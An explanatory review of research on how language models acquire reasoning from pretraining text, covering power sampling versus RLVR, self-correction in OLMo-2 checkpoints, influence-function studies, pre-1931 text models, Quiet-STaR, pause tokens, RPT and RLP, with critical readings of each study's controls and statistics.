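*Power-SMC* (2026) made the method 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. But its gains don't seem to extend to harder questions, which is a bigger problem than its speed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and allowed longer answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On the AIME, a much harder American school competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain for either of two Qwen models. Long answers also seemed to cause trouble for the sampler. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%.

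Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines, since Zhang and colleagues had already lowered the temperature for their ordinary samples. Karan and Du gained 6 to 8 points over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 with the two Qwen models, while Zhang and colleagues gained 2 to 4 with three models. High starting scores don't fully explain the smaller gains, because a Llama model that started at 46% gained only 3.5 points. The sampler didn't find new solutions either. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

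To find out what the base model was missing, Zhang and colleagues then let Qwen3-4B-Base write each answer but substituted the RLVR-trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. The opening word mattered a good deal, much as Wang and Zhou would have predicted. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", without further intervention, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Using the same opening and then the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagreed gave 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain came from the trained model's choices.

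The 4% figure understates RLVR's contribution, because each borrowed token changes everything after it and the answers nearly doubled in length. Still, the base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens. It could evidently carry out most of the steps in these solutions, but it often went wrong in moving from one step to the next. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

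### Self-correction during pretraining

DeepSeek described reflection, a model's habit of recovering from its own mistakes, as something that emerges during reinforcement learning. The company Essential AI looked for it earlier in training. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), it tested 40 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from the open OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a worked solution with planted errors, and others contained the model's own failed solution. Both kinds ended with "Wait,". Six sets of questions covered mathematics, code, logic and trivia.

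The models reached a correct answer at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set when the errors were planted, and in 154 when the errors were their own. The ability appeared early in pretraining. After 198 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Accuracy on planted errors improved steadily with more pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of compute.

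Recovery from the models' own errors improved much less reliably, with correlations from 0.09 on trivia to 0.69 on one code task. The rate at which the models pointed out an error rose more consistently, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.88. The recovery results are weak partly because Essential AI used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.

One success per question set is an easy standard to meet when the largest set has more than 9,000 items. Essential AI also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the text never mentions an error, and a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck. The correlations with compute are better evidence, although they could partly come from models getting better at the questions in general.

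The word "Wait," also accounts for some of the models' self-correction. Without it, the models still recovered from planted errors more often as pretraining went on, but mostly without mentioning them. Base models rarely produce the word themselves, as Kou and colleagues found with OLMo-3. Adding it isn't enough on hard problems, either. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed rules for inserting reflective words into a base model's AIME answers, and none reproduced the benefit of the trained model's later choices. Pretraining seems to give models a limited ability to correct mistakes when prompted, but little tendency to do so unprompted.

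### Which documents teach the steps

The most direct way to find out which documents taught a model to reason would be to remove one, retrain the model and compare. That is far too expensive, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

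Here $\nabla L(x)$ describes how training on document $x$ would push the model's parameters, and $\nabla f$ describes how the log-probability of a given answer changes with those parameters. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million excerpts from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple linear equations.

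For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential excerpts (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Yet the wider sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the models could in principle have relied on them. The influential excerpts more often showed how to solve the kind of problem being asked. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential excerpts included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. Excerpts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared at the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance.

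An excerpt that helped with one slope question usually helped with others with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure and weren't just looking up results. But excerpts that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic or equations, so the study provides evidence that the models learned many separate procedures, but little evidence of a general ability to reason.

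The sample covers only 2.5 billion tokens, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive documents might be rare and fall outside it. They think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show the same pattern. The models that wrote the answers had also been instruction-tuned, and the study does not account for the effect of that tuning.

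In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) started from failures and looked for text that might repair them. They applied RLVR to several small models and searched the attempts for short phrases that predicted a wrong answer. For OLMo2-1B on GSM8K, these phrases were about checking. Attempts that contained "Let's recheck" succeeded 5.6% of the time. For Qwen3-4B on a broader range of mathematics and science, the phrases referred to particular operations. None of the 56 attempts that contained "the inverse of A" succeeded.

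Wang and Chen then used the phrases to search OLMo's open training data and collected 35 million tokens of surrounding text, at least a thousand times less than mid-training typically uses. They trained the base model on this text and repeated the RLVR. Afterwards, attempts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded 50% of the time, while the success rate for attempts containing "Let's recheck" rose only to 6.3%. The difference makes sense, because inverting a matrix has a definite method that the model can learn from text, whereas rechecking helps only if the model can find what went wrong in the problem at hand.

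The repair's effect looks smaller in the final scores. OLMo2-1B averaged 38.2% on GSM8K with the targeted text, 37.4% with no extra text, and 36.2% with the same amount of text found using neutral phrases. Repeated runs varied by about a point. "The inverse of A" appeared in 2,219 attempts after the repair, up from 56, so the model may have been using it on easier questions. Wang and Chen note that the neutral text raised the success rate of attempts containing the failure phrases by a similar amount, and they don't attribute the gain to the repaired weaknesses alone.

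The effect of the text was clearer before RLVR. The targeted tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight benchmarks from 37.5% to 40.5%, while the same amount of random pretraining text lowered it by 4.1 points. Increasing the targeted text to a billion tokens cut the average to 18.8%.

### What "text alone" contains

The description "trained on text alone" is imprecise, because all the models above had probably seen many pages like the slope tutorials. Modern training sets also include material much closer to deliberate teaching, and outsiders can check how much only in open projects.

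The OLMo project is one of them. OLMo-2 was trained late in the process on a selected set of data called the Dolmino mix, which has 50 billion tokens in the version that *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* describes. Mathematics makes up 20% of the mix, scientific papers 5%, Wikipedia 7% and Stack Exchange 2%. Another 60% combines filtered web pages with FLAN, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* used this mix from the first token, so the earliest checkpoint that responded to RLVR had probably been trained on around 800 million tokens of mathematics, as well as some instruction data. This is evidence that a small amount of the right text has a large effect, but it doesn't show that ordinary web pages would have had the same effect.

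The mix also contains many examples of people (or programs) saying they will check their work. Wang and Chen found that phrases like "let's recheck" matched a median of 57,000 documents in it, compared with about 950 for the phrases most associated with success, such as "pizza is cut into". The Dolmino mix can't explain the forgotten cow, because that checkpoint came from the first stage of OLMo-2's training, before the mix was used. However, first-stage web text also contains worked solutions.

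Reasoning written by other models is a more serious confound, because it can turn pretraining into distillation. OLMo-3's mid-training data contains such reasoning traces, and Wang and Chen note that some recent recipes put reasoning data into pretraining itself. Alibaba has not released the training data for its Qwen models, so nobody outside the company can measure how much of it consists of rationales, but there are hints that some of it does. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B-Base continue a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's turn from the model's, and they cite work that describes "Alright" as an opening from Qwen3's training data. If a base model improves when it starts with this word, it may be reproducing a style of solution it was trained on.

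This weakens the sampling results most, since the main experiments in both studies use Qwen models. It matters less for the older findings. Wei and colleagues got PaLM to solve GSM8K problems in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when machine-written reasoning can't have been a large part of PaLM's training text. Base models can therefore learn to work through school arithmetic without rationales from other models. It is much harder to tell whether they could do so without the many solutions people have put online.

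### Models trained only on old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same architecture and amount of compute. The old-text model performed about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on average across standard tests.

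The closest test of reasoning used HumanEval. Levine and colleagues showed the models a few Python functions, asked for a new one and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting one, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model grasped the idea of an inverse function. That may be right, but luck is also a reasonable explanation, because the model had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character.

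The comparison is also imperfect. Some later text got past the date filter, and the model has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. Errors in scanned text also slow learning. In a controlled test, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A poor score could therefore be due to transcription errors rather than the absence of modern worked solutions. The chat version is unsuitable for this comparison because its training used Anthropic's Claude models as a judge and as a conversation partner.

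In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another old-text model, with 7 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens and tested its language understanding and knowledge of historical events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish old-text models and lists two other projects: Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TiMaGPT, a series with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. The TiMaGPT cutoffs predate chatbots, but the models are no larger than the smallest GPT-2, and chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models even in 2022.

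*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the score depended on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write freely. The test measured period knowledge and style, not reasoning, but a chain of thought is also free writing, so the same weakness might limit their reasoning.

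There appears to be no sound published test of whether a model trained only on old text reasons better when it writes out its steps. Even a good test would leave some doubt, because schoolbooks from before 1931 also contain worked examples. But if the date filter worked, the training data would exclude internet tutorials, instruction data and other models' rationales. The models for such a test already exist. The project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the modern twin specifically for controlled comparisons. Researchers could give both base models the same simple word problems and search the continuations of the ten most likely first tokens for chains of thought, as Wang and Zhou did with PaLM-2.

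## Quiet-STaR: rewarding thoughts that help predict web text

Base models pick up short reasoning steps from text, but they rarely write them out unless prompted. In March 2024, Zelikman and colleagues tried to train this habit directly with Quiet-STaR, a method that used only web pages. As far as they knew, it was the first to train a language model to reason in general from text rather than on a chosen set of reasoning tasks.

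Quiet-STaR is based on the premise that a model should be better at predicting what comes next in a text if it can fill in the reasoning writers leave out, such as the skipped steps of a proof. The text itself can then replace STaR's answer key.

### A thought after every token

After every token in a passage, the model writes a thought of at most a couple of dozen tokens before predicting how the passage continues. Writing these thoughts one position at a time would be far too slow, so Quiet-STaR writes them in parallel. Each time a transformer processes a text, it predicts a next token at every position. Given "the cat sat", it might predict "yes" as the first word, "orange" after "the", "saw" after "cat" and "down" after "sat". These predictions don't form a sentence, because each one continues only the original text before it. Quiet-STaR uses each prediction as the first token of a separate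 thought, then runs the model again to get the second token of every thought, and so on.

An attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use at each step, keeps the thoughts separate. A token in a thought can use the passage up to where the thought began and earlier tokens in the same thought, but not other thoughts. Writing 12-token thoughts throughout a 256-token passage therefore takes about 12 passes through the model instead of about 3,000.

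Two new tokens mark the start and end of each thought, and training adjusts how the model represents them. Both representations start as copies of the one for a long dash, because writers often use that dash to show a pause or a thought.

At first the thoughts make predictions worse, since the model never saw such interruptions in pretraining. Quiet-STaR therefore blends the predictions made with and without the thought. A small additional network, called the mixing head, chooses a weight $w$ for each token, and Zelikman and colleagues combine the two predictions as

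$$\log p^{\text{talk}} = w \log p^{\text{init}} + (1-w)\log p^{\text{thought}}$$

Suppose the model gives the true next token a probability of 10% without the thought and 40% with it. The blend is about 11.5% if $w$ is 0.9 and 20% if $w$ is 0.5 (before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1). Blending lets the model start close to its usual predictions and rely more on its thoughts as they improve. When Zelikman and colleagues removed the mixing head and used only the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its benchmark scores did not improve.

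The mixing head also makes training less stable. If it gives a thought no weight, the thought gets no reward, even if it would have predicted the next token perfectly. The mixing head is learning at the same time as the model, so the reward for a given thought keeps changing. Zelikman and colleagues tried separate output networks for thinking and predicting, but this made training too unstable for the model to learn.

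### The reward

At each position, the model samples at least two thoughts, and the reward depends on how well each one predicts the next few tokens of the page. Looking several tokens ahead helps because a thought can be right about the content and still miss the exact next word. While scoring a thought, Quiet-STaR feeds the model the page's real tokens one by one, so that an early wrong guess does not spoil the later predictions. The reward for a thought at position $j$ is

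$$r_j = \log p^{\text{talk}}_j(X) - \log \bar{p}^{\,\text{talk}}_j(X)$$

where $X$ is the true text that follows, $p^{\text{talk}}_j$ is the probability after this thought, and $\bar{p}^{\,\text{talk}}_j$ is the average over all the thoughts sampled at that position. Suppose two thoughts give the true text probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.25, so the rewards are

$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} = \ln 1.6 = 0.47, \qquad \ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} = \ln 0.4 = -0.92$$

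The model then learns through REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_j = -\,r_j\,\mathbb{1}[r_j > 0]\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(T_j \mid X_{:j})$$

Here $T_j$ is the thought, $X_{:j}$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 0 for negative rewards, so the first thought becomes more likely and the second has no effect. Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, though they note this may introduce some bias.

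This reward compares thoughts only with each other. If the model would have given the true text a probability of 0.6 without thinking, both thoughts in the example made the prediction worse, yet the first still gets a reward of 0.47. Quiet-STaR also trains the model on ordinary next-token prediction, which can correct for this by reducing the weight the mixing head gives to thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues also tried rewarding each thought for its improvement over no thought. This worked well, but comparing several thoughts scored about 0.5 points higher on GSM8K and 3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) later adopted the comparison with no thought.

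### Results with Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it mostly on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical and technical web pages, and in one experiment on C4, a much broader collection. They then tested it on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA without training it on either or showing it any worked examples.

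| Mistral 7B, direct answers | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before Quiet-STaR | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| After Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| After Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Zelikman and colleagues also trained Mistral on the same pages without thoughts, because practice on mathematical text alone could have produced such gains. The version trained with thoughts did better.

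Quiet-STaR trained Mistral on very little text. Each training step used eight passages of 256 tokens, and *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. Mistral is unlikely to have learned much arithmetic or common sense from that. It more likely got better at using what it had already learned, although the many thoughts it sampled gave it more practice than the token count suggests.

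Longer thoughts helped more when Huang and colleagues repeated the OpenWebMath experiment. Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 4.9% to 7.2% with thoughts of 8 tokens, 8.4% with 12 and 9.8% with 16. Its CommonsenseQA score rose from 35.4% to 39.3%, 43.4% and 45.3% at the same lengths. The 16-token version also predicted eight tokens ahead instead of four, but this probably made little difference, because Zelikman and colleagues had found no further benefit from looking more than two tokens ahead with 12-token thoughts.

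Thinking barely improved the prediction of an average token. Most tokens can be predicted well without it. For example, "ing" nearly always follows "the person is run". Most of the gains came from a small share of hard tokens, often where it helped to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the first step of a procedure. This fits Prystawski and colleagues' account, in which a rationale supplies a link that the surrounding text leaves out.

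For example, just before a page about magnesium nitride explained how to make the compound, the model's thought started writing out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen. This made it easier to predict that the procedure starts by heating the metal. Other thoughts looked less like reasoning steps and more like guesses at the wording, but they also earned a reward because they helped prediction. One of these included "the more difficult" just before a passage that called part of a proof "trickiest for students".

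In several runs, benchmark scores eventually fell during training. Zelikman and colleagues suggest this was because they weren't training on the benchmarks, so the role of the thoughts could drift. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern, with GSM8K accuracy peaking after about 100 steps and falling by step 150. This is a serious problem for scaling the method up, because early in training a model can get better at predicting web text without getting better at reasoning.

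### How general the improvement was

The best evidence that Quiet-STaR taught something general is that training on mathematical web pages raised the model's score on everyday-knowledge questions by 11 points. Training on C4, a collection of web text with no particular focus on mathematics, also raised that score and the score on GSM8K math problems. But these scores are for answers given without visible working, and Mistral could already do far better on GSM8K by writing out its steps.

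Zelikman and colleagues tested whether Quiet-STaR's hidden thoughts also help when the model writes out its steps. They gave the base model 128 GSM8K questions with the instruction "Let's think step by step", sampled eight solutions to each and took the most common answer. This scored 40.6%, nearly four times the best direct-answer score with Quiet-STaR. Adding the hidden thoughts raised the score to 47.7%, so Zelikman and colleagues present hidden thoughts and written steps as complementary. But the gain is only nine questions, and the standard error of the difference would be about six points if the two scores came from independent samples of 128 questions.

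The Quiet-STaR paper also includes five solutions from each of three models to a question about a woman who sells duck eggs. The base model and the model trained on OpenWebMath without thoughts each got it right once, and both often rambled. The Quiet-STaR model wrote short, orderly steps and got it right four times, but the fifth time it repeated the same line until the sample ended. One question can't establish much, but the contrast suggests that some of the gain may have come from making Mistral's writing less erratic. If so, a lower sampling temperature might have achieved part of the same effect. The samples were quite random, and Karan and Du later found that making sampling less random greatly improved base models' mathematics without any training.

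The way Zelikman and colleagues scored direct answers raises a similar concern. They measured the probability the model gave the correct answer as a share of the total it gave all valid answers. Suppose the model gives the correct option in a five-option question 40% and each of the others 15%. It already prefers the correct option but scores only 40%. If training raises that to 60%, the score rises by 20 points even though the model's choice is the same. Greater confidence lowers the score on questions where the model prefers a wrong option, so it can raise the overall score by itself only if the model is right often enough.

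The starting scores may also reflect an unfamiliar format more than weak reasoning. Huang and colleagues used the same scoring method on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Base Mistral scored 45.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts raised this only to 54.7%. A model that starts below chance can gain a lot just by learning that it should choose between the options given.

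The type of training text also mattered. Zelikman and colleagues chose OpenWebMath because they expected more of its tokens to benefit from reasoning, and their gains on C4 were roughly half as large. Thought length doesn't explain the difference. With 16-token thoughts, Huang and colleagues gained 4.9 points on GSM8K and 9.9 on CommonsenseQA from OpenWebMath, while the C4 run, also with 16-token thoughts, gained 2.2 and 6.3. Quiet-STaR needs no answer key, but it seems to work best on pages where people have written out a lot of their reasoning. The magnesium example comes from a page with a question, an answer and a heading for the explanation.

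Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, which had 7 billion parameters and was already pretrained, and that it would be valuable to know whether the method works when training a model from scratch. They expect a better model to benefit disproportionately, as has often happened with other reasoning methods. Two benchmarks are also limited evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, especially since one mostly tests everyday knowledge.

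They had a better reply to the objection about computation. The version described on Hugging Face's *quietstar-8-ahead* page writes eight tokens of thought before each token of output, so a 100-token answer requires about 800 hidden tokens. Zelikman and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since there was no other general way to use more computation to predict a token. They also suggest reducing the computation by having the mixing head estimate a thought's usefulness before the model writes it, so that the model could skip thoughts that were unlikely to help. This would be harder to learn, because a thought is easier to judge once it has been written.

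### Pause tokens: computation without content

The extra computation might explain the gains even if the content of the thoughts did not matter. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) had studied extra computation on its own by training models with a "pause" token that carries no information. The model's output is ignored until after the last pause, but each pause gives every layer another position at which to process the text before the model answers.

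Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of C4, inserting pauses at random places. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, adding 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. On eight of the nine tasks, the larger model did better than one trained without pauses. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and up to 8 on CommonsenseQA, but only 1 on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

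Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller and less consistent gains. Putting rows of dots before an ordinary model's answers had no effect, as Wei and colleagues had already found with LaMDA. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining strongly biases a model towards answering quickly. If they are right, Quiet-STaR could work better when used from the start of pretraining than when added to a finished model.

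Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with the fine-tuning version of the pause method, since they also began with a pretrained model. In that version, pauses raised the CommonsenseQA score from 26.9% to 28.8% but lowered the GSM8K score, and adding more pauses usually made results worse. Quiet-STaR's gains were much larger and grew with the length of the thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that thoughts made of several tokens make reasoning more effective than pauses do.

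That is probably true, but the comparison is rough. Goyal and colleagues used a much smaller model, trained it on each task and scored its written answers, whereas Zelikman and colleagues did no task training and scored probabilities. A fairer test would train Mistral on the same pages with pauses in place of the thoughts.

Limited depth is a better reason to expect thoughts to do more than pauses. The model doesn't write the pauses, so it can't use them to carry a result back through its layers. With ten pauses, a 24-layer network is still limited to a calculation 24 layers deep, while ten written tokens allow about 240. Pauses can still help a shallow network, because they enlarge the set of functions it can compute, as London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned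 parity with pauses and appeared unable to learn it without them.

Researchers are still working on both ideas. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) compares four rules for where to place pauses during fine-tuning, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in abstract tokens that people can't read.

### Fast Quiet-STaR: removing the thoughts again

Huang and colleagues wanted to keep Quiet-STaR's gains without its extra computation. They first trained a model with 16-token thoughts, then shortened the thoughts to 12 tokens and then to 8, on the theory that a model learns to produce concise thoughts more easily after training with longer ones. In the last stage they removed the thoughts altogether and rewarded the model when it predicted the page's next token better than the 8-token version had with a thought.

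The scores below are averages over GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SIQA (a test of social common sense). The times are how long Mistral takes to produce its first token.

| Method | Thought tokens | Delay | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 0.03 s | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.74 s | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.31 s | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.31 s | 41.7% | 53.5% |
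| Fast Quiet-STaR, last stage | none | 0.03 s | 41.0% | 54.4% |

Shortening the thoughts gradually worked much better than training with short ones from the start. It beat the original 16-token method on Mistral but not on Qwen. The extra training steps don't seem to explain the improvement, since ordinary Quiet-STaR got worse after step 100 and lengthening the thoughts in stages didn't help.

Huang and colleagues also printed thoughts the models generated on a GSM8K question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Just before the answer, the 8-token version of Quiet-STaR generated "Q: The", which doesn't help solve the problem, while Fast Quiet-STaR generated "2 + 1". This is a single chosen example, but it suggests that the original method often hadn't learned to reason in only 8 tokens.

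The most surprising result is that the models lost so little when the thoughts were removed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had absorbed the reasoning and could now do it internally. This is possible for calculations short enough to fit within a network's layers. But the models would also have lost little if much of the original gain had come from better-fitting answers or greater confidence, neither of which requires a thought. The last stage also adjusts the probabilities of the page's own tokens, so it resembles ordinary training on mathematical text with some tokens counting more than others. Huang and colleagues compare the final model with the untouched base model, not with one trained on the same pages in the ordinary way.

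Quiet-STaR also tested whether the improvement carried over to written reasoning. With a majority vote over six step-by-step solutions, base Mistral scored 43.3% on GSM8K and the final model 52.4%. Greater confidence in a direct answer can't explain this gain, because the model had to write out a solution and reach the right number. However, if training only made the model's solutions less erratic, the majority vote would also be right more often, and the test has no control for that.

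## Later attempts to train thinking on ordinary text

Quiet-STaR's thoughts were at most a couple of dozen tokens long, and its benchmark scores sometimes fell during training. From 2025, several research groups tried to improve the method. Some let the model write much longer thoughts at far fewer places in the text, and changed the rule for rewarding them. Others had a second model write the thoughts and inserted them into the training text. Using a second model makes training simpler but reintroduces the worked examples that Quiet-STaR had avoided.

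### RPT: one point for the right token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research applied RLVR to next-token prediction, using the text itself to check the model's guesses. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the model reads a passage up to some point, reasons in writing and then makes one guess about what comes next. The guess earns a reward of 1 if it matches the text exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight such attempts at each position.

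One passage about vectors breaks off after the words "go over some". The model's thought includes "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates, along with the observation that teaching materials often give steps or examples after formulas. An all-or-nothing reward is harsh here, because a guess of "examples" gets no reward if the author wrote "steps". Dong and colleagues also tried giving wrong guesses a little credit, based on the probability the model assigned them, and this worked about as well. To save effort, they used a small model to find the positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those.

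On held-out text, the trained 14-billion-parameter model correctly guessed 45.1% of the easiest set of uncertain tokens and 23.8% of the hardest. Before training, it got 41.6% and 20.4% by predicting directly, so reasoning for up to about 8,000 tokens after training improved its accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. When the untrained model had to reason first, it got only 3.3% and 1.4%. Much of what it learned from RPT was therefore how to do an unusual task. Rewording the instruction alone doubled its success rate before training, from 3% to 6%.

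Dong and colleagues also fitted a curve to show that accuracy rises predictably with training compute. The fit is close, but it is weak evidence about larger scales because the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only six checkpoints, over a 12-fold range of compute.

RPT also improved the model's answers to ordinary questions. The model's score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 51.2% to 56.3% on a set of 200 questions with checkable answers, a gain of about ten questions. Ordinary training on the same text cut the second score to 10.7%. The large gap between the two methods mainly shows how easily ordinary training can destroy a habit of long reasoning, and it leaves open how much a base model would gain from RPT.

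The main objection to the experiment is that its starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had seen a great many rationales before RPT began. Dong and colleagues list this among their limitations. The training text also contained worked reasoning, since it came from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. RPT improved this model, but that does not show that a model can learn to reason from ordinary text without worked examples.

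### RLP: a reward for better odds

Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, designed RLP for base models and gave it a more forgiving reward. Call the text so far $h$ and the true next token $y$. A thought $c$ earns the amount by which it raises the log-probability of $y$:

$$r(c) = \ln p(y \mid h, c) - \ln q(y \mid h)$$

The first term uses $p$, the model's prediction after the thought, and the second uses $q$, the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that sees the same text but no thought. After each training step, the copy's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the model's current ones. RLP picks one random token per document and has the model write 16 thoughts there, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the thoughts, and the model is not also trained in the ordinary way to predict the text.

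Suppose the copy gives the true token a probability of 20%. After one thought the model gives it 40%, and after another only 10%. The rewards are

$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} = 0.69, \qquad \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = -0.69$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the copy lag behind the model as a compromise between freezing it and updating it fully at every step. The model could outperform a frozen copy more and more easily just by getting better at this kind of text, whatever it wrote in its thoughts. They expect that if the copy matched the model at every step, the difference would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

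In the published algorithm, however, the copy has no effect on what the model learns. RLP subtracts the average reward at each position before it updates the model, and the copy's prediction is the same for every thought there, so it cancels. If the copy in the example gave the true token 60%, the rewards would be −0.41 and −1.79, but the first thought would still be 0.69 above the average and the second 0.69 below it. RLP therefore compares thoughts with each other, as Quiet-STaR did, and a thought that makes the prediction worse can still become more likely. Hatamizadeh and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that moving probability to the least harmful thought still improves the average reward.

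They also tested four speeds for the copy, and the trained models averaged between 38.8% and 39.5%. If their code follows the published algorithm, these differences are due to chance, which suggests that gaps of less than a percentage point between RLP runs mean little.

### How much of the gain came from the text

Training on the same text might have helped even if the model wrote no thoughts, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also gave the base model ordinary training on it. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in percent, before and after training on a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web pages. "Later training" means fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by RLVR.

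| Average score | At the start | Ordinary training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, as published | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Mathematics, as published | 24.35 | 30.77 | 31.74 |
| Mathematics, recalculated | 29.22 | 36.92 | 38.08 |
| Science and general knowledge | 34.50 | 32.01 | 39.68 |
| Overall after later training, as published | 39.34 | 39.90 | 42.51 |

The published mathematics averages divide the sum of five scores by six, so both they and the overall averages are too low. Most of the mathematics gain came from the text whether the published or recalculated averages are used. In the recalculated row, RLP added 8.9 points and ordinary training added 7.7.

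RLP's advantage is mostly in science and general knowledge, and part of that advantage exists because ordinary training made the model worse there. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score fell from 50.1% to 42.0% with ordinary training and rose to 56.1% with RLP. The overall average gives extra weight to science and general knowledge, where RLP did best, by counting them twice, once for greedy answers and once for sampled ones.

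RLP uses much more computation per token of text than ordinary training because the model also generates thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore ran a second control on Nemotron-CrossThink, a set of questions with reasoned answers. RLP with 170 million tokens of this data raised the average from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary training on the same tokens reached 35.0%, but this was only about 28 updates at the reported batch size. The better control used 6 billion tokens to match RLP's total computation, and reached 38.0%. The match favoured ordinary training because it counted each token of a thought as a full training token, although writing a token takes only about a third as much computation as training on one.

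So extra computation alone doesn't explain RLP's gain. But this control used worked examples, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues report no equal-compute control for the papers, textbooks or web data. Even the web data consists of question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages.

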